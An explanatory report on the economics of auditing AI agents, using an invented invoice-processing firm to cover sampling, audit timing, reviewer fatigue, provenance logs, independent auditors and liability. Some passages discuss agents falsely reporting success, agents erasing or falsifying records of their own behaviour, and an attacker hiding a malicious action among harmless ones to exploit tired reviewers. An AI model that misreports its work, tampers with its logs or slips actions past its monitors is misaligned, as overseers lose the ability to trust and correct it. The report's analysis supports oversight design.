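Suppose a clerk checks n randomly chosen invoices and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p and her checks are perfect, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 checks that find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The same confidence quickly becomes more expensive to get as failures become rarer.

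| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost at $3 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $900,000 |

The sample in the last row would take three months of the firm's entire output. If clerks catch only 80% of errors, every sample must be a quarter larger. An agent also needs an error rate well below the limit to pass reliably. If its true error rate were half the limit, it would produce a clean sample only 22% of the time.

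Finding a common failure takes far fewer audits than ruling out a rare one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing how well people understand research done by AI systems, with some of the audits chosen at random. If a quarter of the audits would reveal a failure, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% would, the same chance requires 459 audits.

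Sampling is a poor defence against rare, ruinous failures. A $3 check on every invoice would pay for itself against a 1-in-100,000 failure only if that failure cost more than $375,000. A firm might do better to limit what the agent can do, for example by capping the size of its payments.

### How long to wait between audits

Some faults affect many invoices. If the agent learns the wrong tax code for a supplier, it will keep applying that code until someone notices. A periodic audit can find such faults, and the firm has to decide how often to run one.

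Suppose an audit costs c, new faults arise at a rate of λ per year, and each costs L per year until an audit finds it. If the firm audits every T years, it spends c ÷ T per year on audits. Faults arise evenly between audits, so each stays hidden for T ÷ 2 years on average, and the yearly loss from faults is λ × L × T ÷ 2. The total is:

yearly cost = c ÷ T + λ × L × T ÷ 2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of audits but increase the loss from faults. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

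best interval = √(2 × c ÷ (λ × L))

Suppose an audit costs the invented firm $20,000 and two new faults arise each year, each affecting 100 invoices a year at $400 per invoice. Then L is $40,000, and the best interval is 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months, with a yearly cost of about $56,600. Annual audits would raise that cost only to $60,000, so the firm need not get the interval exactly right. Quarterly audits would raise it to $90,000.

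If the firm bears only a quarter of the loss, its own best interval doubles to about 17 months. The total cost, including losses to suppliers and customers, then rises to about $70,700 a year. The firm's best audit frequency is proportional to the square root of the loss it bears, so ignoring three-quarters of the harm halves the frequency rather than cutting it by three-quarters.

The formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, cause steady losses and never surface without an audit. It also assumes that each audit finds every fault, that the firm repairs each one immediately, and that audits do not affect how often faults arise. If each audit instead had an independent 80% chance of finding a given fault, the best interval would fall to about 7 months. If audits found every fault but faults could also surface on their own, after 18 months on average, the best interval would rise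 to about 10 months.

An audit schedule may also become too infrequent as a deployment grows. If the firm's volume quadrupled and each fault affected four times as many invoices, the firm should audit twice as often.

### When the checked party responds to the audit

People and companies behave differently when they expect an audit, but AI agents may not. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive to do something only in the sense that training makes that behaviour more likely. If the invented firm rents a fixed model and audits its work each spring, the prospect of an audit will not by itself make the model more careful. Someone would have to use the results in its training or tell it about the audits. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes putting a short record of the agent's budget, bonus terms and next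 review into its instructions.

The economics of audits therefore applies most directly to the people and companies around the agent, such as the vendor that runs it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a case where one party knows the outcome and the other can learn it only by paying to verify it. Suppose a vendor runs the invoice agent, collects discounts for early payment, and owes the firm a share. Only the vendor knows how much it collected. If the amount it paid the firm depended on an unaudited report, it would always report the figure that let it pay the least.

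In Townsend's solution, the vendor pays a fixed sum, say $10,000 a month, and the firm audits only when the vendor claims it collected too little to pay. The firm spends nothing on audits in months when the vendor pays in full. Townsend used this result to explain why bonds pay a fixed amount unless the borrower goes bankrupt, and why insurance policies have deductibles.

In general, the reports worth verifying are those that someone would gain by faking. For AI agents, these are often reports of success, because developers and deployers reward agents for completing tasks. A firm that investigated only the invoices its agent reported as failed would miss any failure reported as a success. But agents report success on nearly all tasks, so checking every such report would cost almost as much as checking all the work.

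Random audits can reduce the cost of auditing. Townsend showed in a simple example that verifying some suspicious reports at random can be better than verifying all of them, and acknowledged that this was a major criticism of his own rule, which verifies every suspicious report. Mookherjee and Png (1989) found in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that random audits are optimal in very general circumstances, and that the auditor should reward people whose reports prove truthful.

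An audit deters lying if:

chance of an audit × penalty ≥ gain from lying

The bookkeeping company saves $3 each time it skips a check its client has paid for. If an audit can establish whether the check took place, and the penalty for skipping it is $300, auditing 1% of invoices is enough to deter skipping. At $20 per audit, this costs the client an average of 20 cents per invoice. With a $30 penalty, the client would have to audit 10% of invoices, at an average of $2 per invoice. The client can audit records of the checks straight away, but it couldn't penalize the company for wrong payments until the errors surfaced.

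*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same trade-off to design audits of people who claim benefits or credit. One of its examples is a Virginia rule that charges toll evaders the toll plus up to $100. With a $5 toll and the maximum $100 charge, catching about one evader in 21 would make evasion unprofitable.

### Why a huge penalty is not enough

By this logic, the client could audit one invoice in a million and threaten a $3 million penalty. But the bookkeeper might be unable to pay, and an honest mistake could ruin it. The client might also lose interest in auditing, because it would expect to find nothing.

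Agarwal and colleagues model this last problem with a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that decides whether to check. In the balance between the two, doubling the difference in reward between good and bad behaviour halves the audit rate but leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. Misbehaviour depends on the auditor's own rewards. If false alarms carry no penalty, the model gives:

share of work that is bad = cost of an audit ÷ reward for catching bad work

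At equilibrium, 10% of the work is bad if a catch earns the auditor ten times the cost of an audit, and 1% is bad if it earns 100 times the cost. This equilibrium is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards while both AI models train. In tests on programming tasks, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52%. The tests used a small model, so they are only early evidence about more capable agents.

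A deployer can avoid some of the problem by committing to a fixed audit rate, perhaps through a contract with an outside auditor. The audits must continue even after months without a finding.

### Predictable dates and surprise visits

A party that knows when the next audit will come can prepare for it and relax afterwards. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found this pattern in American nursing homes, where staff effort and patient survival both fell after an inspection and rose as the next one approached. They estimate that making inspections unpredictable could increase effort by the same amount as holding 12% more of them.

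*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment with vendors who sold hake illegally. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other schedule tested. Frequent visits helped them learn the pattern. Similarly, clerks who know that the accountant always examines March's invoices may check those more carefully than other months'.

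But random timing leaves faults hidden for longer. If the invented firm's audits were equally likely to fall on any day, with the same average interval of 8.5 months, faults would stay hidden for 8.5 months on average instead of 4.25. Some audits would come too soon after the last one to find much, and others would come very late. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows that periodic reviews are best when the inspector mainly wants information, and random inspections are best when the inspector mainly wants to motivate effort. When both matter, the best policy leaves a firm alone for a set period after an inspection. At the end of that period, the inspector visits some firms and leaves the rest open to random visits.

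Varying the time between audits slightly at random costs little. If the invented firm chose each interval at random between 6 and 11 months, faults would stay hidden only about 3% longer than with a fixed interval of 8.5 months, which would cost about $800 a year. Audits would still be partly predictable, since nobody would expect one within six months of the last.

### Paying for a closer look only when it helps

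A contract can use the same two tiers as automated monitoring, with the customer using a cheap check to decide whether to pay for an expensive one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to customers who buy work from an AI provider that may secretly use a cheaper model than they want. The customer sees a rough signal of quality, decides whether to inspect further, and pays the provider according to the results.

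The first test used 805 prompts and three OpenAI models, of which GPT-4o was the best. The cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and in an inspection a person compared the answer with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer inspected only short answers and paid $0.47 for each one that beat the reference. The customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. This gave the provider enough reason to use GPT-4o and left the customer 14% better off than the best contract without selective inspection. The size of the gain depends on the assumption that each answer that beats the reference is worth $2.

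The second experiment used success rates from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The customer ran two tests of the provider's work and could then pay for eight more. When the further tests were cheap, the customer did best to run them only after the work had passed both initial tests. When they were more expensive, the customer did best to run them only after the work had failed both, presumably because a good model rarely fails both. At still higher prices, the customer did best not to run them. When Saig and colleagues varied the number of tests, three initial tests and 17 further ones worked best.

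These contracts suit work whose quality can be judged immediately by inspecting it more closely. They would not help the invented firm with a wrong payment that looks correct until the supplier complains. The cost of inspection can also cancel out the entire benefit of a deal. In one of their examples, better work is worth $2 and costs the provider $1, but the necessary inspection costs another $1, so the customer gains nothing.

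### The limit on how much people can review

The calculations so far assume that clerks catch 80% of errors however many invoices they check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens if reviewers tire. An automated guard scores the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

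| Reviews before fatigue | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action for review was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them. An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

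Turan states that these results follow from the assumed pattern of fatigue, not from a study of people. The two-thirds figure is also a poor guide for deployers, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where far fewer actions are dangerous, the safest share would probably be much lower. The labels are open to dispute too, since three AI models playing different kinds of reviewer agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

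Checking more invoices could still lead the invented firm to catch fewer errors. Suppose the same staff had to check 10,000 ordinary invoices in addition to the 10,000 high-risk ones. The extra invoices contain only about 22 errors, so if the staff caught less than 75% of the errors in the combined set, they would catch fewer in total than before.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. If the remaining work exceeds the limit, the deployer should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Delaying an invoice by a few days usually costs less than checking it carelessly, but an agent that handles urgent orders would need spare reviewers.

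## Can outside auditors trace late failures and report them truthfully?

The audit calculations so far assume that an auditor can find out what the agent did and will report it honestly. Suppose a supplier complains that the invented firm never paid an invoice from 18 months ago, and the ledger shows that the money went to a company with a similar name. An outside accountant would need records from the time of the payment to establish whether the agent or a clerk chose the payee, which version of the agent was running, and whether it had permission to make that choice. If the firm pays her fee and would rather not hear what she finds, she also needs an incentive to report it truthfully.

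### Which agent, for whom and with what authority

Much of the difficulty in tracing late failures is authentication. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools for it. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A certificate is a verifiable claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can include both the linked identity and the certificates.

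The ID belongs to an agent instance, which is the model and its software running for one user, with their own history, memory and tools. A thousand firms may run the same invoice agent, but a clerk's mistaken correction at one firm may have taught only that firm's instance to confuse two suppliers.

Existing credentials can trace some of an agent's actions. An OAuth token, which lets a program use an online service on someone's behalf, can show the accounting system that the invoice agent made an entry. But the token works for only one service, so it can't connect that entry with what the agent did on a supplier's website, or with the work of a second agent that the first agent asked to search for the supplier. Internet addresses are no better, because they change and several users may share one. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could link sub-agents, such as the one searching for the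 supplier, to the agent that created them.

Attribution can be hard without such a link, as it was after the attack on Hugging Face. IDs might not have helped much there, because an agent breaking into a website has little reason to show one. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that a service that handles both agents and ordinary software would struggle to demand IDs, since ordinary software has none. IDs are more promising for agents whose deployers want others to recognise them, such as the invoice agent.

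Authority is harder to establish than identity. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that the law usually holds a principal responsible only for actions within an agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction to pay one invoice has clear limits, but their example of an instruction to make $1 million does not. As instructions become more general, even an accountant with a perfect record of what the firm asked for may be unable to say whether the agent's action was authorised.

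Identification also poses privacy risks. Chan and colleagues stress that an identity can be bound to an agent without being published. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs to seek redress, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But a leak of activity records linked to IDs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting, and attackers could also steal the IDs.

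### Will agents make identity checks cheaper?

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *The Coasean Singularity*, they argue that agents lower the costs of verifying identity and enforcing contracts, which makes new kinds of market possible. But Hadfield and Koh say that the systems for identifying and registering agents are currently missing.

An invoice agent could check a supplier's registration number, address and bank details against public registers for a few cents, while a clerk would need several minutes. This check is cheap because someone already maintains a register of companies. No equivalent register exists for agents, so the supplier can't check as easily who is behind the agent that contacts it. Someone would have to pay to set one up before individual checks became cheap.

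A cheap check before payment does little to help an accountant who reviews the payment 18 months later, unless the agent recorded what it checked and what it found. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

Auditors have to be able to trust the records they find. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might be able to erase or falsify records of their own behaviour. They cite a theoretical result by Pei on markets where traders rely on one another's records to punish cheating. In these markets, cooperation always breaks down if traders can manipulate their records and stay in the market for a long time. Permanent records also have a drawback, since customers may crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories.

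Cryptographic provenance makes tampering visible. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry invalidates every code that follows. A digital signature shows which person or system made the entry.

Catalini and colleagues say the cost of verifying a piece of work includes the cost of establishing which model version, tools, data, people and permissions were involved in producing it. Provenance records lower this part of the cost. If they bring the total below the verification budget, the task moves from the Runaway Risk Zone into the Safe Industrial Zone. For example, the short-tenured finance manager refused a $3 check because it was worth only $2.50 to her. If signed records cut the clerk's time by a fifth, the check would cost $2.40 and the manager would order it.

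Catalini and colleagues also expect a "provenance premium", meaning that buyers will pay more for work with a credible history. This could ease the lemons problem among bookkeeping companies, because a client could ask for a signed record of each check, which careless bookkeepers couldn't provide. The signature would prove that a clerk opened and approved the draft, but not that the clerk read it.

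Like authentication, provenance does not show that the agent paid the right company. It does not make a wrong payment surface any sooner, although it should make the investigation afterwards cheaper. A tamper-evident log also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

Catalini and colleagues recommend cryptocurrency systems as the easiest way to make provenance portable between companies. A firm that only has to convince its own auditor could use a simpler method and send her the latest code from its log at the end of each month. She could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the earlier entries.

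### How many failures outlast the log

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the bank that uses agents to assess new clients might be covered, but an ordinary invoice agent probably would not be. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

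Six months is short for slow failures. If a hidden failure has the same chance of surfacing in every month, the share that surfaces only after the firm has deleted the log is:

share too late = e^(−retention period ÷ average time to surface)

With an average delay of 18 months, this is e^(−6 ÷ 18), or 72%. Of the 500 errors that the invented firm's agent makes each month, about 358 would surface after the log had been deleted. The middle column of the table shows the result for other retention periods. The right-hand column uses the earlier mixture of errors that surface quickly (after one month on average) and slowly (after 69 months), which has the same overall average.

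| Firm keeps the log for | Surface too late, constant chance | Surface too late, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 96% | 64% |
| 6 months | 72% | 23% |
| 1 year | 51% | 21% |
| 3 years | 14% | 15% |
| 5 years | 4% | 10% |

The mixture makes the six-month minimum look much better, but nearly all the errors that still surface too late are slow ones, so extending the period from six months to a year helps very little. To choose a sensible period, a firm would need to know how long its errors take to surface, and it can learn this only from errors that have already surfaced.

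A short retention period also limits regular audits. An accountant who examined the invented firm's agent every 8.5 months, the best interval in the previous section, would find no logs for the first two and a half months of each interval. The invoices and ledger would normally survive, because tax rules usually require firms to keep them for years. She could learn from them whom the agent paid, but not why. If the agent was still making the same mistake, she could look for the reason in its recent logs, but an update might have changed the agent's behavior by then.

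Storage itself should be cheap for a firm like this. Processing an invoice produces about 10,000 tokens of text, as in the monitoring example, or roughly 40 kilobytes. At 100,000 invoices a month, five years of logs would take up 240 gigabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $4.80 a month. Adding a 200-kilobyte PDF of every invoice would raise that to about $29.

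These figures exclude the work of protecting the logs, making them searchable and collecting the parts that other companies hold. The longer a firm keeps logs that contain personal data, the larger a liability they become. As a compromise, the firm could keep the full text for a limited time and keep a short record of each payment, with the agent's ID, version and permissions, for much longer.

### Who pays the auditor?

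Good records are of little use if the auditor has a reason to ignore them. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from buying one.

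The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

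Factories chose and paid their own auditors. As formal safeguards, an audit company could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts the average cost of a full audit at 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

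The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
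- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

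Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported readings just below the limit for 73% of factories, where a report would attract little attention. The table compares the two systems. Its last two rows cover all pollutants and follow from the study's regression estimates.

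| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |

The gap between reported and actual compliance fell from about 29 percentage points to 5, a reduction of roughly 80%. These gaps can also be turned into miss rates. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings broke the limit but auditors reported only 15.5% as doing so, which means they let through about 65% of violations. Under the new system they let through about 14%. (Both rates would be somewhat higher if auditors also reported some clean readings as violations.)

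Some auditing companies worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system than in the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the effect depends on a few factories with extreme readings under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

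Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do have some evidence on accuracy pay, since reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, after allowing for trends. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because everyone in the new system got accuracy pay at the same time.

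Pay alone probably doesn't explain the auditors' honesty. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit to do the work properly. Accuracy could add at most 17,500 rupees to the fee. An auditor who cared only about that year's income might therefore have kept inventing numbers and accepted the lowest rate. Fear of losing future work or a licence may have made up the difference.

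### From factories to AI agents

J-PAL, the research centre that published the summary, considers it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would work in other audit markets, but Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. The conflict of interest is not unique to Gujarat. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

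Customers of AI audits could immediately start comparing the price of an audit with the cost of the work. If tracing 200 invoices from PDF to payment takes an accountant 40 hours, an audit that costs less than 40 hours of her pay should make the customer suspicious.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI agents. In Gujarat, a second measurement with the same equipment a few days later gave a reasonable estimate of the truth, and the pollution limits were fixed numbers. A second accountant who re-examines a sample of the agent's invoices can establish whether the first accountant did the work. But a payment to the wrong supplier may look correct to both of them until the unpaid supplier complains. If both rely on the same AI model to read the logs, they may also miss the same errors.

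Planted errors offer a way around this. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal from 2012, also by someone named Rahman, in which whoever pays for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varies enough on its own. An AI auditor's client could insert known errors into the records before each audit and would learn within weeks how many the auditor had found and reported. As with clerks, the test is useful only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones.

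Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit companies took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Participants in NIST's workshops said that qualified people are hard to hire for monitoring AI, so there might be few AI auditors to draw from. If there were only two or three, the audited company could still try to stay on good terms with all of them.

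Finally, the Gujarat regulator could act on what auditors told it. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. An honest report on an AI agent would probably change less if nobody who read it could penalize the deployer. After the experiment, the regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes.

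### The audit schemes of 2026

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of AI companies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Under the act, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York also regulate such developers but do not require these audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

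The developer therefore hires its own auditor, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system. The Illinois law requires the auditor to be independent, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting and publishing the results. Publication may help, because other experts can look for gaps in a report. But an auditor with no other connection to the developer may still want it to renew her contract.

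A central fund might not be a large step from what Illinois already plans. When the state's bill passed, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that developers would have to pay fees in proportion to their share of the cost of administering the law. The state could in principle collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

These audits also differ from Gujarat's in what the auditor examines. The law firm Akerman says that they will determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols. A developer writes much of the standard it will be audited against, whereas a factory couldn't choose its own pollution limit. The law lists the subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models. Internal use is relevant to slow failures because OpenAI's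 Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both arose in internal work.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* applies to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which is less than 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the law. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), so the law has not yet produced any audit results or prices.

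Other schemes are looser. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also receive reports of misconduct. A register could help customers avoid bad auditors, but wouldn't by itself change who chooses and pays them. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, so a company that hired a lenient auditor would face no penalty under it.

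### Audits for deployers

The Illinois law and the White House accord target companies that build AI models or supply the technology for them. An auditor who confirmed that a developer had followed its safety framework would not look at the invented firm's payments. Chan and colleagues similarly think that certificates could be ineffective at the company level if many users modify and deploy their own agents. The invoice agent's errors may come from the firm's supplier list or its clerks' corrections, which the developer has never seen.

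Deployers and their customers could still borrow the Gujarat design. For example, the clients of several bookkeeping companies could pay into a common fund that chooses accountants by lot and has a second accountant repeat a fifth of the audits. If an audit cost $20,000, the repeats would add an average of $4,000 per audit.

The possible gain is much larger. In the previous section's example, two new faults appear each year, and each costs $40,000 a year until an audit finds it. If clients bear the loss and audits are annual, a 65% miss rate, as under Gujarat's old system, would mean that a fault lasts 2.4 years on average and clients lose about $189,000 a year. A 14% miss rate would cut the average duration to eight months and the annual loss to about $53,000.

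Gujarat's miss rates may not apply to accountants. The calculation also assumes that faults never surface without an audit, which exaggerates the losses under both systems. It also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding a fault, but an auditor who wanted to keep a client happy would probably overlook the same fault every year, and clients would then have to wait for it to surface by itself.

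## Can liability and insurance make deployers pay for late failures?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to buy every check that is worth its cost, and no others. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the total cost of a risky activity as:

total cost = cost of care + chance of harm × loss

The efficient level of care minimizes this total. If the bookkeeping company that runs the invoice agent owes its clients $400 for every error, a $3 check saves it $9.60 on average on a high-risk invoice and 71 cents on an ordinary one. The company will therefore check only the high-risk invoices, which is also the best policy for the company and its clients together.

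Under strict liability, the company pays for every error, including those its clerks miss, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because a careful firm owes nothing under that rule. For the bookkeeping company, checking high-risk invoices is worth the cost if it expects to pay at least $125 per error under strict liability, or at least $100 under negligence.

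### How delay weakens the threat

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything it owes. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his model, such people take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

Delay can make a solvent firm judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes for the harm it causes. Suppose the bookkeeping company has $1 million. If errors surfaced within a month and nobody checked anything, it would owe about $200,000 at any time, which it could pay. If they took 18 months to surface, the hidden errors would come to $3.6 million. Checking the high-risk invoices would reduce that to about $1.9 million, still more than the company has. If a scandal led all its clients to audit their books at once, the company would lose everything with or without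 the checks. If claims arrived gradually, it could pay them out of income, and the checks would still save it money.

Some firms seem to exploit this limit. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that when an input was hazardous to make, large firms tended to buy it from small firms with few assets. A large company could likewise hand its riskiest agent work to a small contractor.

A late claim can fail for other reasons. The company may have closed, the client may no longer be able to prove what the agent did, or the limitation period (the legal deadline for suing) may have passed. English law, for example, generally allows six years from a breach of contract, and a contract may set a shorter deadline. The table shows what a $3 check on a high-risk invoice is worth to the company when each obstacle applies by itself, before discounting.

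| Obstacle to claims | Errors surface after 18 months on average | After 69 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.60 | $9.60 |
| About 10% of such companies close each year | $8.35 | $6.10 |
| Clients must sue within six years of the error | $9.42 | $6.22 |
| Clients must claim within one year of the error | $4.67 | $1.53 |
| Clients need the agent's log, which the company keeps for six months | $2.72 | $0.80 |

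The figures assume that a hidden error has the same chance of surfacing every month. Ordinary legal deadlines for suing matter little at 18 months, and some legal systems count the time only from when the victim could have discovered the harm. Lost evidence matters much more, which gives a deployer a reason to delete its logs early unless the law requires it to keep them or courts count the missing records against it.

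In principle, a contract could make up for lost evidence by setting damages above the loss. If clients can prove only 28% of errors, damages of about $1,400 for a $400 error would restore the deployer's incentive. But Bauer notes that common-law courts may strike down damages out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer's calculations assume, without estimates from cases, that courts would enforce about three times the loss in the United Kingdom and no more than the loss in the United States. Where higher damages are unavailable, Bauer suggests using logs and audit trails to make fault easier to prove.

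### The precedent of asbestos

Asbestos is the best-known case of liability for slow harm. Workers who breathed in its fibres often developed cancer 20 to 50 years later. *Asbestos Litigation*, a RAND study (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005), estimates that about 730,000 people had brought claims in the United States by the end of 2002. The claims named at least 8,400 companies and had cost them and their insurers about $70 billion. Claimants kept about 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went on legal and other costs. At least 73 of the companies had gone bankrupt. Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1982, and the trust that took over its claims later cut payments to about 5% of each claim's value.

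Liability eventually transferred a lot of money to victims, but too late to influence the managers who had exposed the workers, because most of those managers had long since retired. The precedent fits an invoice agent only loosely, since a wrong payment surfaces much sooner and harms nobody's health. It fits better where an agent's work, such as a building design, may stay in use for decades.

### Should the developer or the operator pay?

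When an agent fails, the law could hold either its developer or its deployer responsible. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models this choice, calling the deployer the operator. The developer decides how much to invest in the AI's reliability and sets a price. The operator decides whether to buy the AI without seeing that investment. If bought, the AI recommends for or against a risky activity. A reliable AI is always right, while one that hallucinates, or produces confident but false output, is right half the time by chance.

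The operator can pay to check the AI before acting. A check reveals a hallucination with some probability, but doesn't reveal the right answer. If the activity turns out badly, the liable party must compensate outsiders for their loss, and the operator's reputation also suffers.

In one illustration, the activity earns the operator 4. In 30% of cases it also causes a loss of 20 to outsiders and 4 to the operator's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and reveals 80% of hallucinations. If the AI is reliable 70% of the time, a check cuts the chance of harm from 4.5% to 0.9%. The formulas of De Chiara and colleagues then give the operator these expected gains, before it pays for the AI:

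| Who pays for the harm | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1.48 | 1.74 |
| Developer | 2.38 | 1.92 |

The operator checks only if it is liable for the harm. Checking costs money and leads the operator to discard some recommendations that were right by luck. If the developer pays for the harm, the operator gains too little from checking to make it worthwhile.

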